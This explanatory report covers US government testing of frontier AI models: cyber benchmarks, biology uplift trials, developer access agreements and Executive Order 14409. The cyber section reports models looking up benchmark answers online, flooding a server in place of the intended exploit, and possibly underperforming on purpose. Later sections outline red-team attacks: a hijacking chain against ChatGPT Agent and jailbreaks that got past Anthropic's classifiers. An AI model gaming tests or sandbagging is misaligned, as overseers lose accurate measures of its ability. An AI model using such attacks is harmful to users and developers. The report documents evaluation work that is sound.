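Cyber benchmarks become outdated quickly. AISI relied on Cybench for its tests in late 2024, but by July 2026 CAISI classed both Cybench and CVE-Bench as "historical". The UK institute has had to move from questions in a chat window to contest challenges and then to simulated networks. In 2024 it had no challenges for its two highest skill levels, which cover state hackers. It said such tests were inherently hard to automate because states put so much skill and money into attacks.

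Small tests also produce unstable scores. The upgraded Claude solved 36 percent of the UK institute's apprentice challenges in the first 2024 report and 46 percent in the second. That level had only 13 or 14 challenges, so one more success could raise the score by more than seven points.

A model's score also depends on how much effort the testers put into drawing out its ability. On Cybench, o1 solved 45 percent of challenges within ten attempts, but single attempts succeeded 34.5 percent of the time on average. A model with a 10 percent chance on each independent attempt has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Ten attempts is a reasonable allowance for an attacker working on a stolen file at home, but too generous for one whose first mistake sets off an alarm.

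Results also depend on how many messages or tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) a model is allowed. o1 kept solving more challenges as its number of messages grew, after other models had leveled off. For The Last Ones, the testers allowed 100 million tokens. A well-funded criminal gang could allow more, so a failure within the limit does not prove that a model is incapable.

CAISI found that some models had cheated when it searched its own test records with a language model and checked the successful cases by hand. On Cybench, it found three cases of GPT-5 looking up an answer or walkthrough online and one of o3 doing so. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially written request that exploited a known flaw. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding.

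These two kinds of cheating have different implications for security. Looking up a contest answer makes a model seem more dangerous than it is, because doing so would not help it exploit a flaw that nobody has written about. Flooding a server inflates the model's score for exploiting the flaw being tested, but it is still evidence that the model can do damage, since the server does go offline. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, though it may have missed some cases.

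In *CVE-Bench*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a developer of the benchmark of that name said that an agent can also underperform on purpose if it recognizes a capture-the-flag exercise. An agent from the speaker's laboratory had exploited up to 60 percent of 15 selected flaws, but the speaker doubted that such a small set represented real software. CVE-Bench was an attempt to represent it better.

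Even the simulated networks are easier than many real ones. The Last Ones has no active defenders, imposes no penalty for setting off alerts and always contains a path to the goal. The UK institute and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. Its success is much weaker evidence that it could attack a bank with a security team on duty all night.

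## Chemical, biological and critical-infrastructure testing

Chemistry and biology have no safe equivalent of a practice network, so testers use substitutes, such as exam questions about ordinary research and harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Most public results are on biology, with far fewer on chemistry and almost none on attacks against infrastructure.

### Why a secret test can look like a weapons program

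The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members, including the United States, to develop biological weapons, but it allows protective research. It has no inspectors to distinguish the two. A foreign government could mistake a classified AI test for weapons work, with no easy way to check, and might start its own weapons program in response. The test materials are also dangerous, because the answer key to a good exam on making a weapon would help anyone trying to make one.

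According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Biden's roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, due in May 2025, had to set the tests' scope and priority, guard against misunderstandings about them, protect sensitive information and plan for methods that agencies could sustain.

No agency appears to have announced the completion of the roadmap or the start of the Energy Department's pilot project, which was due two months later. The agencies may have completed both in secret, merged them into other work or dropped them. Trump's repeal of NSM-25 in June 2026 ended any remaining duty to carry them out. Some chemical and biological testing survived the change of president, since NIST still listed both fields among CAISI's national-security evaluations in March 2026.

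### What the agencies contribute

The Department of Homeland Security mainly contributes knowledge of threats. In April 2024, seven months before the taskforce began, it submitted a report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as part of its work on AI (DHS, 2024).

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has biomedical scientists who can judge whether a model's advice would work. NIH and Homeland Security specialists helped with the biology tests of o1, but what they did is unclear. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI explains how CISA and NSA specialists reviewed the cyber transcripts but doesn't give a similar explanation for biology.

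The national laboratories have biologists, working laboratories and cleared staff in the same organization, so they can test people as well as models. Los Alamos has published a small study of this kind.

CAISI can also get private benchmarks from outside the government. In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed Scale AI, the research organization RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, among the groups with agreements that can provide them. CAISI can therefore run at least some biology tests without asking another agency for questions.

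AISI had also asked the public for information and advice on AI models built for chemistry and biology. NIST published the request, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), three weeks before Biden signed NSM-25.

### AISI's biology exams

AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. It used 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories and compared the models with Ph.D.-level experts.

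| Category | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 33 | Weaker | Weaker |

The results depended heavily on how AISI ran the exam. Both models did much better on sequence questions when they could write and run Python programs. When AISI asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, o1 matched the experts. When AISI removed the answer choices from some sequence questions, o1's scores generally fell, though many of its wrong answers were off by only one. AISI also had to estimate the experts' scores because the experts, unlike the models, could decline to answer.

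None of the questions was about weapons. Neither evaluation had a chemistry section, so the nearest public example of a chemical test with government involvement is DualChem, which came two years later. The UK institute ran its own biology tests on both models but did not publish the findings.

AISI said it was still uncertain how o1's biological abilities translated into real-world risk, partly because it had no data from laboratory studies with people. Los Alamos later ran such a study on o1, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had o1 and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1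 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

The Los Alamos team learned more from watching people work. Volunteers using an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team concluded that researchers should study how a model helps or misleads people, and that formal significance tests make little sense for such varied participants. Their paper came out a year after o1's release, too late to affect it. Los Alamos belongs to the taskforce, but the study is evidence only of what one member can do.

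### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial than earlier laboratory studies, which had involved ten people or fewer. One of those earlier studies, an Anthropic study with eight participants listed by Gupta and colleagues, found no evidence of uplift.

Hong's team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

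Participants worked on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers often use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2 percent) and five with only the internet (6.6 percent) succeeded. The difference was not statistically significant.

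Some results suggested that the models helped. In the model group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

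The trial is good evidence against the very large effect that the researchers had planned for, but it was too small to provide more than weak evidence against a moderate one. They had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks, and far fewer did. If the models had nearly doubled the internet group's success rate, to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the increase.

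The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. Because the result suits the industry, this funding is a reason for some caution, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

### High exam scores and failed experiments

By the time of the trial, models were already beating experts on many biology exams. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a co-author of the trial wrote for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four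 sets that had expert scores.

These results fit the Hong trial because answering a question is only a small part of doing an experiment. A novice must also ask the right question, notice a bad answer and follow a good one by hand. Even on the computer-based tasks, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

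Success at a series of tasks also depends heavily on the hardest ones. Suppose a novice has independent chances of 60 percent of growing the cells, 30 percent of assembling the DNA and 30 percent of producing the virus. The chance of doing all three is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 5.4 percent. If a model raises only the first chance, to 75 percent, the total rises to just 6.8 percent, or about one more success in a group of 77 people. A model can therefore really help with one task but make almost no visible difference to the final result.

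The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants who used the models ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

The trial could also understate the danger, because its participants may not have been good at using the models. They had only four hours of training with AI, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model find a fault. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not have helped much. The trial did not include trained biologists, who would be more likely to spot a wrong sequence and ask for another, and who may be the more worrying users.

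### What newer models change

The trial's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release and found that it outscored every human expert on SecureBio's question sets. Its results on tasks for agents were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes record scores on several benchmarks for that model, which OpenAI released to selected organizations in June 2026. OpenAI turned off its biological-risk filters for both tests.

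Newer systems may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. That is a better reason to expect a different result than higher exam scores alone, since the 2025 models also had high scores. Hong's team pointed to specialized biology systems that make fewer errors in analyzing DNA sequences. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools, from planning an experiment to running automated equipment.

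Improvements of this kind would affect the hardest tasks. In the example above, if a model also doubled the chances of assembling the DNA and producing the virus, to 60 percent each, 27 percent of novices would finish instead of 5.4 percent. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with late-2026 models, but it does give later researchers a measured baseline for how rarely novices succeed with the internet alone.

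The co-author who wrote for METR proposed running such trials about twice a year to check what the faster exams seem to show. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Two a year at that price would use nearly 40 percent of CAISI's $10 million budget, but companies could share the cost. Four new frontier models came out during the first trial, so companies are unlikely to wait for a trial before each release.

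Until someone repeats the trial, the government will depend mainly on exams and on outside testers, who have little power. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some companies give testers less access than others do, and that the companies often decide what testers may examine. SecureBio wants the government to require independent biology tests for any model it buys or deploys, and to give some legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it reveals. SecureBio is itself a tester and would probably gain work from a testing requirement.

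### Power grids and water systems

The taskforce's founding announcement also listed critical infrastructure. In this area, an agency can test whether a model helps someone attack a power grid or water system, test the AI that a power or water company uses, or advise such companies on using AI safely. CISA and its partners have done a good deal of advising and offer to test operators' systems, but there is very little public evidence that they test whether models help attackers.

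Such a test needs more than an ordinary practice network, because power stations and water plants run on industrial control systems, which open valves and switch circuits. An attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the software. UK AISI named knowledge of critical infrastructure as one of nine cyber skills worth testing, but US AISI and UK AISI reported that the UK institute did not assess this skill in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI also ran no automated test of the skill on o1. Its later Cooling Tower exercise simulates an attack on industrial control systems. No comparable test under the taskforce's name appears to be public.

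CISA intended to take part in testing new models. Soon after the taskforce began, Spring and Bawa wrote that CISA would help it build new methods and benchmarks and would supply cybersecurity expertise. CISA's review of o1 fits that description, but the transcripts it reviewed were of general hacking puzzles. It is not public whether CISA's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos covered threats to infrastructure. CISA may have lost influence over this work since then, because the White House left it out of the AI task force formed that autumn.

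CISA's testing for operators grew out of its ordinary security services. At an organization's request, CISA tries to break into its systems, scans them for known flaws and checks their settings. Spring and Bawa wrote that organizations had already begun asking CISA to test language models the same way. If a water company gives a chatbot access to its maintenance records, for example, CISA could check whether an outsider can trick the chatbot into revealing them. That test would help the company, but it wouldn't show whether the same model could help someone attack a different water company.

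The guidance is the easiest part to trace:

- In April 2024, Homeland Security published guidelines on AI risks to critical infrastructure, prepared with CISA.
- That October, Biden told Homeland Security, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department to publish unclassified guidance on known weaknesses in AI systems where appropriate, as the R Street Institute noted.
- In May 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners issued advice on protecting the data that organizations use to train and run AI.
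- In December 2025, CISA and several partners, including the NSA, published principles for using AI in industrial control systems.
- In October 2026, CISA and NIST issued their practices for handling incidents with AI agents.

None of these documents required the taskforce, and Homeland Security's guidelines came out before it existed.

### Conventional military capabilities

Even less is public about testing for "conventional military capabilities", which NIST also listed in 2024. No test of whether a model would give an enemy such capabilities appears to have been published under the taskforce's name, and NIST's March 2026 list of CAISI's national-security evaluations did not include the subject. The Government Accountability Office has done somewhat similar work on terrorist attack plans, but it is not known to be a taskforce member.

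The Defense Department also tests AI for its own forces and sets rules for using it. Those tests are meant to show whether a system works reliably, so they would not measure how much a model helps an enemy.

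## Company agreements that give the government access to models

The government needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and AISI first secured that cooperation from Anthropic and OpenAI. On August 29, 2024, it announced a memorandum of understanding with each company that would give AISI access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and AISI planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements.

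Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. AISI did not explain which models counted as "major" or how long before release it would receive them. Neither AISI nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda.

In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI and its partners had renegotiated "previously announced partnerships" to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk took these partnerships to be the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, while Nextgov took them to be earlier agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

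A third developer may have signed a memorandum before May. In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (the General Services Administration). Separate memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK institute and the GSA would make four, so the "3" may count only AI companies. But NIST could also have counted all its company memoranda as one item, with the UK institute and the GSA as the other two.

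### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to test models before release, assess them afterward and do related research. Anthropic had revealed Claude Mythos four weeks earlier, and The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* credited that model with prompting the expansion. Five American developers now had agreements with CAISI, but Meta did not.

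Microsoft described its own agreement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft and NIST would develop better ways to probe AI systems for misuse, unexpected behavior and failures, and share datasets and procedures so that others could repeat the tests. Microsoft signed a separate agreement with the UK institute. It argued that companies need governments for this work because institutions such as CAISI, and the agencies they work with, have national-security expertise that companies lack. Microsoft did not mention the taskforce.

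The Commerce Department soon removed its announcement from its website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported on May 11 that the link to the announcement led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. The department did not immediately explain why. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* noted that the removal did not necessarily mean the government had canceled the program.

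### What the wording commits anyone to

In the announcement, NIST mostly described what the agreements allow and what companies already do. It promised very little.

| Subject | NIST's wording | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The agreements "enable government evaluation" | Companies accept such tests in principle, but NIST gave no number of models or minimum notice |
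| Safeguards | Developers "frequently provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards | Nothing; this is a description of past practice |
| Other agencies | Evaluators from across government "may participate" | Companies have apparently agreed to let other agencies in, but no agency has to send anyone |
| Classified tests | The agreements "support testing in classified environments" | Companies allow such tests in principle, but NIST did not announce any |
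| Fixes | "Voluntary product improvements" | Nothing; each company decides what to fix |

NIST mentioned the taskforce only as a way for evaluators to give feedback. The sentence does not make clear whether they would also join the tests through the taskforce. An NSA specialist, for example, could perhaps arrange directly with CAISI to take part in a test and use the taskforce only to comment afterward.

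According to NIST, CAISI does the testing and other agencies may help, but several news reports went further. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the taskforce itself will evaluate the models. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, wrote that other agencies' evaluators would participate through the taskforce, which is one possible reading of NIST's description. Nextgov reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", although NIST had written only that the agreements support such testing. Readers of these reports could easily conclude that the taskforce is the government's main tester.

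The agreements could contain stricter terms than those in the press release, such as a requirement that a company hand over each new model a fixed number of weeks before release. Outsiders cannot check this without the text of the agreements.

### How testers get access

NIST's March slides list three things that CAISI gets from its memoranda. The first is "privileged access" to models before and after release. The second is confidential sharing of test results, which developers can use to improve their safeguards and evaluators can use to improve their methods. The third is a waiver of the terms of service, so that testers may jailbreak a model and look for security flaws. Without the waiver, testers would be breaking the company's rules and might lose their accounts during the work. For the UK institute, OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts for misuse.

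Access can mean much more than a login. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic described what it gave the two institutes:

- Versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could work out an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past stronger and stronger defenses.
- Prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet put into use.
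- Documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about and exactly which requests it prohibited.
- The scores that its filters gave to each attempt, so testers could see whether a change in wording had brought them closer to getting through.

Ordinary attackers have none of this help, so testers may find flaws that criminals would take far longer to discover. This is useful for fixing problems early, but it makes the results a poor measure of how easily the public could break the same safeguards.

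CAISI gets private benchmarks from outside groups under different contracts, such as cooperative research agreements. More than 290 organizations also belong to a consortium under one such agreement. A benchmark's owner may not want a developer to see the questions, and the developer may not want the owner to see its model. Edwards reported that in March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

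It is unclear how far confidentiality extends within the government. CAISI promises companies that it will keep results confidential, but one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national-security agencies for use in their own work. A developer that welcomes the NSA's help in finding a flaw might not want the agency to use that flaw against foreign users of the same product. By May 2026, the companies had presumably accepted some sharing, since NIST announced that evaluators from other agencies could take part. The limits on sharing would be in the agreements' unpublished terms.

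Agencies can also get access to models outside CAISI's agreements. NNSA tested Claude for nuclear risks through its own partnership with Anthropic, which began before AISI had signed any agreement.

### Flaws that the testers found

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of the government's testing. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. At first, OpenAI's other protections seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to take control of the computer systems available to the agent in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI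 fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used that access to learn how the system worked, but it red-teamed the released product, so customers were probably already using it when CAISI found the flaws. This is a good argument for continuing to test after release. It also shows the limits of testing a model alone, because part of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws in the product built around the model.

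Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic had the two institutes attack its "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks. The testers got past early versions with hidden instructions and disguised requests. They also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, but one attack led it to redesign the safeguards because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

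The published accounts make it hard to tell how much of this work CAISI did. Anthropic credited most of the findings to "government red-teamers" without separating the two institutes. OpenAI did separate them, and its account of testing biological safeguards is about the UK institute, which submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI also said it gave the UK institute models with reduced safeguards, but that does not show what it gave CAISI. NIST later credited the improvements at both companies to CAISI's research, done in partnership with the UK institute. Neither the companies nor NIST credited the taskforce. OpenAI described CAISI's team as experts in cybersecurity and AI agents and did not mention help from other agencies.

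The companies chose what to publish, and they described flaws they had already dealt with. But OpenAI had little to gain from inventing an attack that worked half the time on its own product, so the basic account is credible.

A more serious gap is that both companies wrote mainly about weaknesses in safeguards and products. OpenAI mentioned that CAISI had evaluated its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but gave no results. Those evaluations are closer to the taskforce's main concern. Their findings are also harder to act on, because removing dangerous knowledge from a model is more difficult than repairing a faulty filter, which a company can do in a day.

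OpenAI's later post *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* again credited the two institutes with "concrete improvements" and argued that evaluators increasingly need to disclose which system they tested, which tools it had and how they checked the results. The public has no such details for most of CAISI's tests.

### More than 40 evaluations

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", according to NIST's announcement. The preceding text covers tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so "such" could refer to all three. The evaluations could also involve far fewer than 40 models, because NIST did not say what counts as one evaluation. CAISI might count a model's cyber and biology tests separately, or count its attack on each new version of a safeguard as another evaluation.

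Very few of these evaluations are public. Before the announcement, the center appears to have published full reports on five occasions: for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026. Only Claude and o1 came from companies that had signed agreements. The public share is less than 5 percent if the figure of 40 covers only work under the agreements, and about 12 percent if it also includes the Chinese models.

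CAISI carried out 40 evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements, or about one every 15 days. Even if it had spent its entire budget of $10 million a year on them, it would have spent an average of only about $420,000 on each. By comparison, the laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million. Most of CAISI's evaluations were therefore probably automated exams, agent tasks or short periods of red-teaming, unless other agencies or companies paid for much of the work.

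NIST did not report how many evaluations involved the taskforce, how many found a serious danger or whether any led a company to delay a release. Some evaluations were of advanced models that "remain unreleased". A company may keep a model for its own use or may not have finished it, so this does not mean the government stopped their release. Claude Mythos Preview could be one of the unreleased models, since Anthropic was withholding it from the public and CAISI was reportedly testing it in April.

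In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews but expected it to continue testing internally, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published its results on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. There were few reports on American models to pause, because no full evaluation of one appears to have come out since the o1 report in December 2024.

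Senator Budd's office asked the White House that month to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and developers build better models and tests. General results and methods are the easiest to publish, since details of an unfixed flaw would also help attackers.

### Should access stay voluntary?

Voluntary agreements were quick to arrange and needed no new law. AISI signed its first two within ten months of its founding, whereas Congress was still considering bills in 2026 to give CAISI a legal basis. Voluntary terms are also easier to change when the technology changes. OpenAI's work with CAISI, for example, grew from testing models to running test attacks on a whole product.

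Supporters also think that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told Nextgov that CAISI was the right part of government to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". Anthropic's account gives this view some support. The company says it was in daily contact with its government testers at critical times and gave them a list of its known weaknesses. Its engineers might have volunteered much less if they had expected a penalty for what the testers found.

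The Next Web argued against relying on such agreements because companies can withdraw at any time, and a developer that discovered something dangerous in its own model could legally skip the test and release the model anyway.

The risk of reputational damage and regulation would probably deter a company from openly withdrawing from its agreement. But a company could limit access less visibly, such as by sending CAISI a model three days before release or providing only the version with full safeguards. Outsiders would not notice, because they don't know what the company agreed to provide. Publishing the terms would help them notice, and would not reveal any flaws in a model.

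Companies also have no known duty to act on what CAISI finds. OpenAI and Anthropic acted quickly on the flaws they described, but they had strong commercial reasons to fix them. No public account of CAISI's testing describes a finding that called for a long delay.

The agreements may also be less voluntary than they look. The Next Web suggested that companies cooperate partly to avoid legislation, and noted that the Defense Department had already blacklisted Anthropic in the dispute over military use of Claude. The administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with the UK institute, then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies complied. If they did, they withheld unreleased models from the institute that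 had done much of the work they praised a year earlier.

Trust also depends on who runs CAISI. Chris Fall, the director who announced the May agreements, had resigned by July 20, Axios reported. That spring, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, according to a report relayed by Reuters. A company willing to show its weaknesses to a small technical office might be more careful if it expected political appointees to see them.

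OpenAI now wants more than voluntary agreements. Its post *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and for a stronger CAISI. Another post discusses working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, since one national system would be simpler for it than different rules in each state.

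Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to submit their most capable models and leaving the details of each test to an agreement. That would prevent a company from quietly dropping out, and its engineers could still work closely with the testers. It would not settle what happens after a bad result unless Congress also gave someone the power to delay a release.

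## Executive Order 14409 and the shift of cyber testing to the NSA

On June 2, 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order put the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA in charge of assessing how well AI models can hack. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, kept only an advisory role.

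The order followed weeks of infighting that began after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos. In May, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, Washington Post) reported that Commerce officials and national-security aides were fighting over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. One person called it a "knife fight". According to Lawfare, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had proposed an evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) described the same dispute, and a source told Axios that CAISI's staff had been told, without explanation, to take down the web page about the new company agreements.

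The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a third, pro-industry faction and reported that Trump had dropped a planned order at the last minute. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March, stopped opposing the order once the review period was cut to 30 days.

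### What section 3 requires

Section 3 gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring their models to the government. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce secretary, who would act through the director of NIST. Trump did not name CAISI or the taskforce, but a phrase about coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate" allows their involvement without requiring it.

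Accounts differ on which of the three agencies leads. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a group led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA first for benchmarking and Treasury first for the framework. The order assigns both tasks to all three agencies and lists Treasury first.

The benchmarking process must produce a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define further. The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. This second list of advisers omits Treasury and NIST, so NIST can comment on how the process should work but has no guaranteed say in where the threshold lies.

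The wording leaves some doubt about how far the director's power extends. The grant of power follows a clause about determining the threshold, so on a narrow reading the director sets the threshold and someone else could decide whether a particular model meets it. The order leaves that second decision to "the Federal Government". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the broader view that the director does both. In practice the director probably does, because only people who know a secret threshold can apply it.

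Because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models are above it, as Ropes & Gray points out. They also had no chance to comment on the criteria, as they usually would on a federal standard. But if the threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which hacking abilities worry the NSA most.

### Thirty days before what?

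Under the order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organizations that get a model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the developer and the government choose them together. The 30 days therefore come before this early release, although news reports often describe them as a review before the model's wider release.

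Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1. The government's access could begin on August 2, which is 30 days before the banks get the model and 60 days before the public does. If the developer planned to release the model to everyone at once, it would be unclear what date to count back from. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government its model the day before the banks got it would still fit the description.

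The period applies only to models that the government has already found to be covered. Trump set no time limit for the assessment that comes before that finding, and it can begin while a model is still under development. The Brennan Center worried that 30 days was too short for testers and developers to settle disagreements about a model's dangers and agree on fixes. A company could avoid much of that time pressure by coming forward early, but it is not required to.

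The order does not specify what the government should do with its 30 days. Further testing is the obvious use, but Trump also wanted defenders to have these models. In section 2, he told CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

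Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, so the government kept its powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary system could become an informal requirement if most large developers join, because a company that stayed out would look careless.

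The Congressional Research Service identified several gaps in the order. Developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the dangers. The order relies on money that agencies already have, and it leaves unclear who would do the technical work of building the benchmarks. The service also warned that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a more attractive target for spies.

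### The end of NSM-25

On June 5, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). Most of it deals with how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. In one sentence, it also "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance".

The White House's *Fact Sheet* called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. Both complaints are about the government's own use of AI. The White House gave no reason for ending tests of what outsiders might do with companies' models, and may not have had those tests in mind.

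These requirements nevertheless ended, at least as presidential orders. Agencies no longer had to send their safety-test results to CAISI within 30 days. NNSA was no longer under instruction to evaluate models for nuclear risks, and the plans for classified chemical and biological tests lost their legal basis. Annual reports to the president were no longer required.

NSPM-11 set new tasks related to testing:

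- By September 3, White House officials had to plan more computing power for national-security agencies. The plan was to include an AI "test range", if Congress provided the money.
- By October 3, the NSA and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national-security work.
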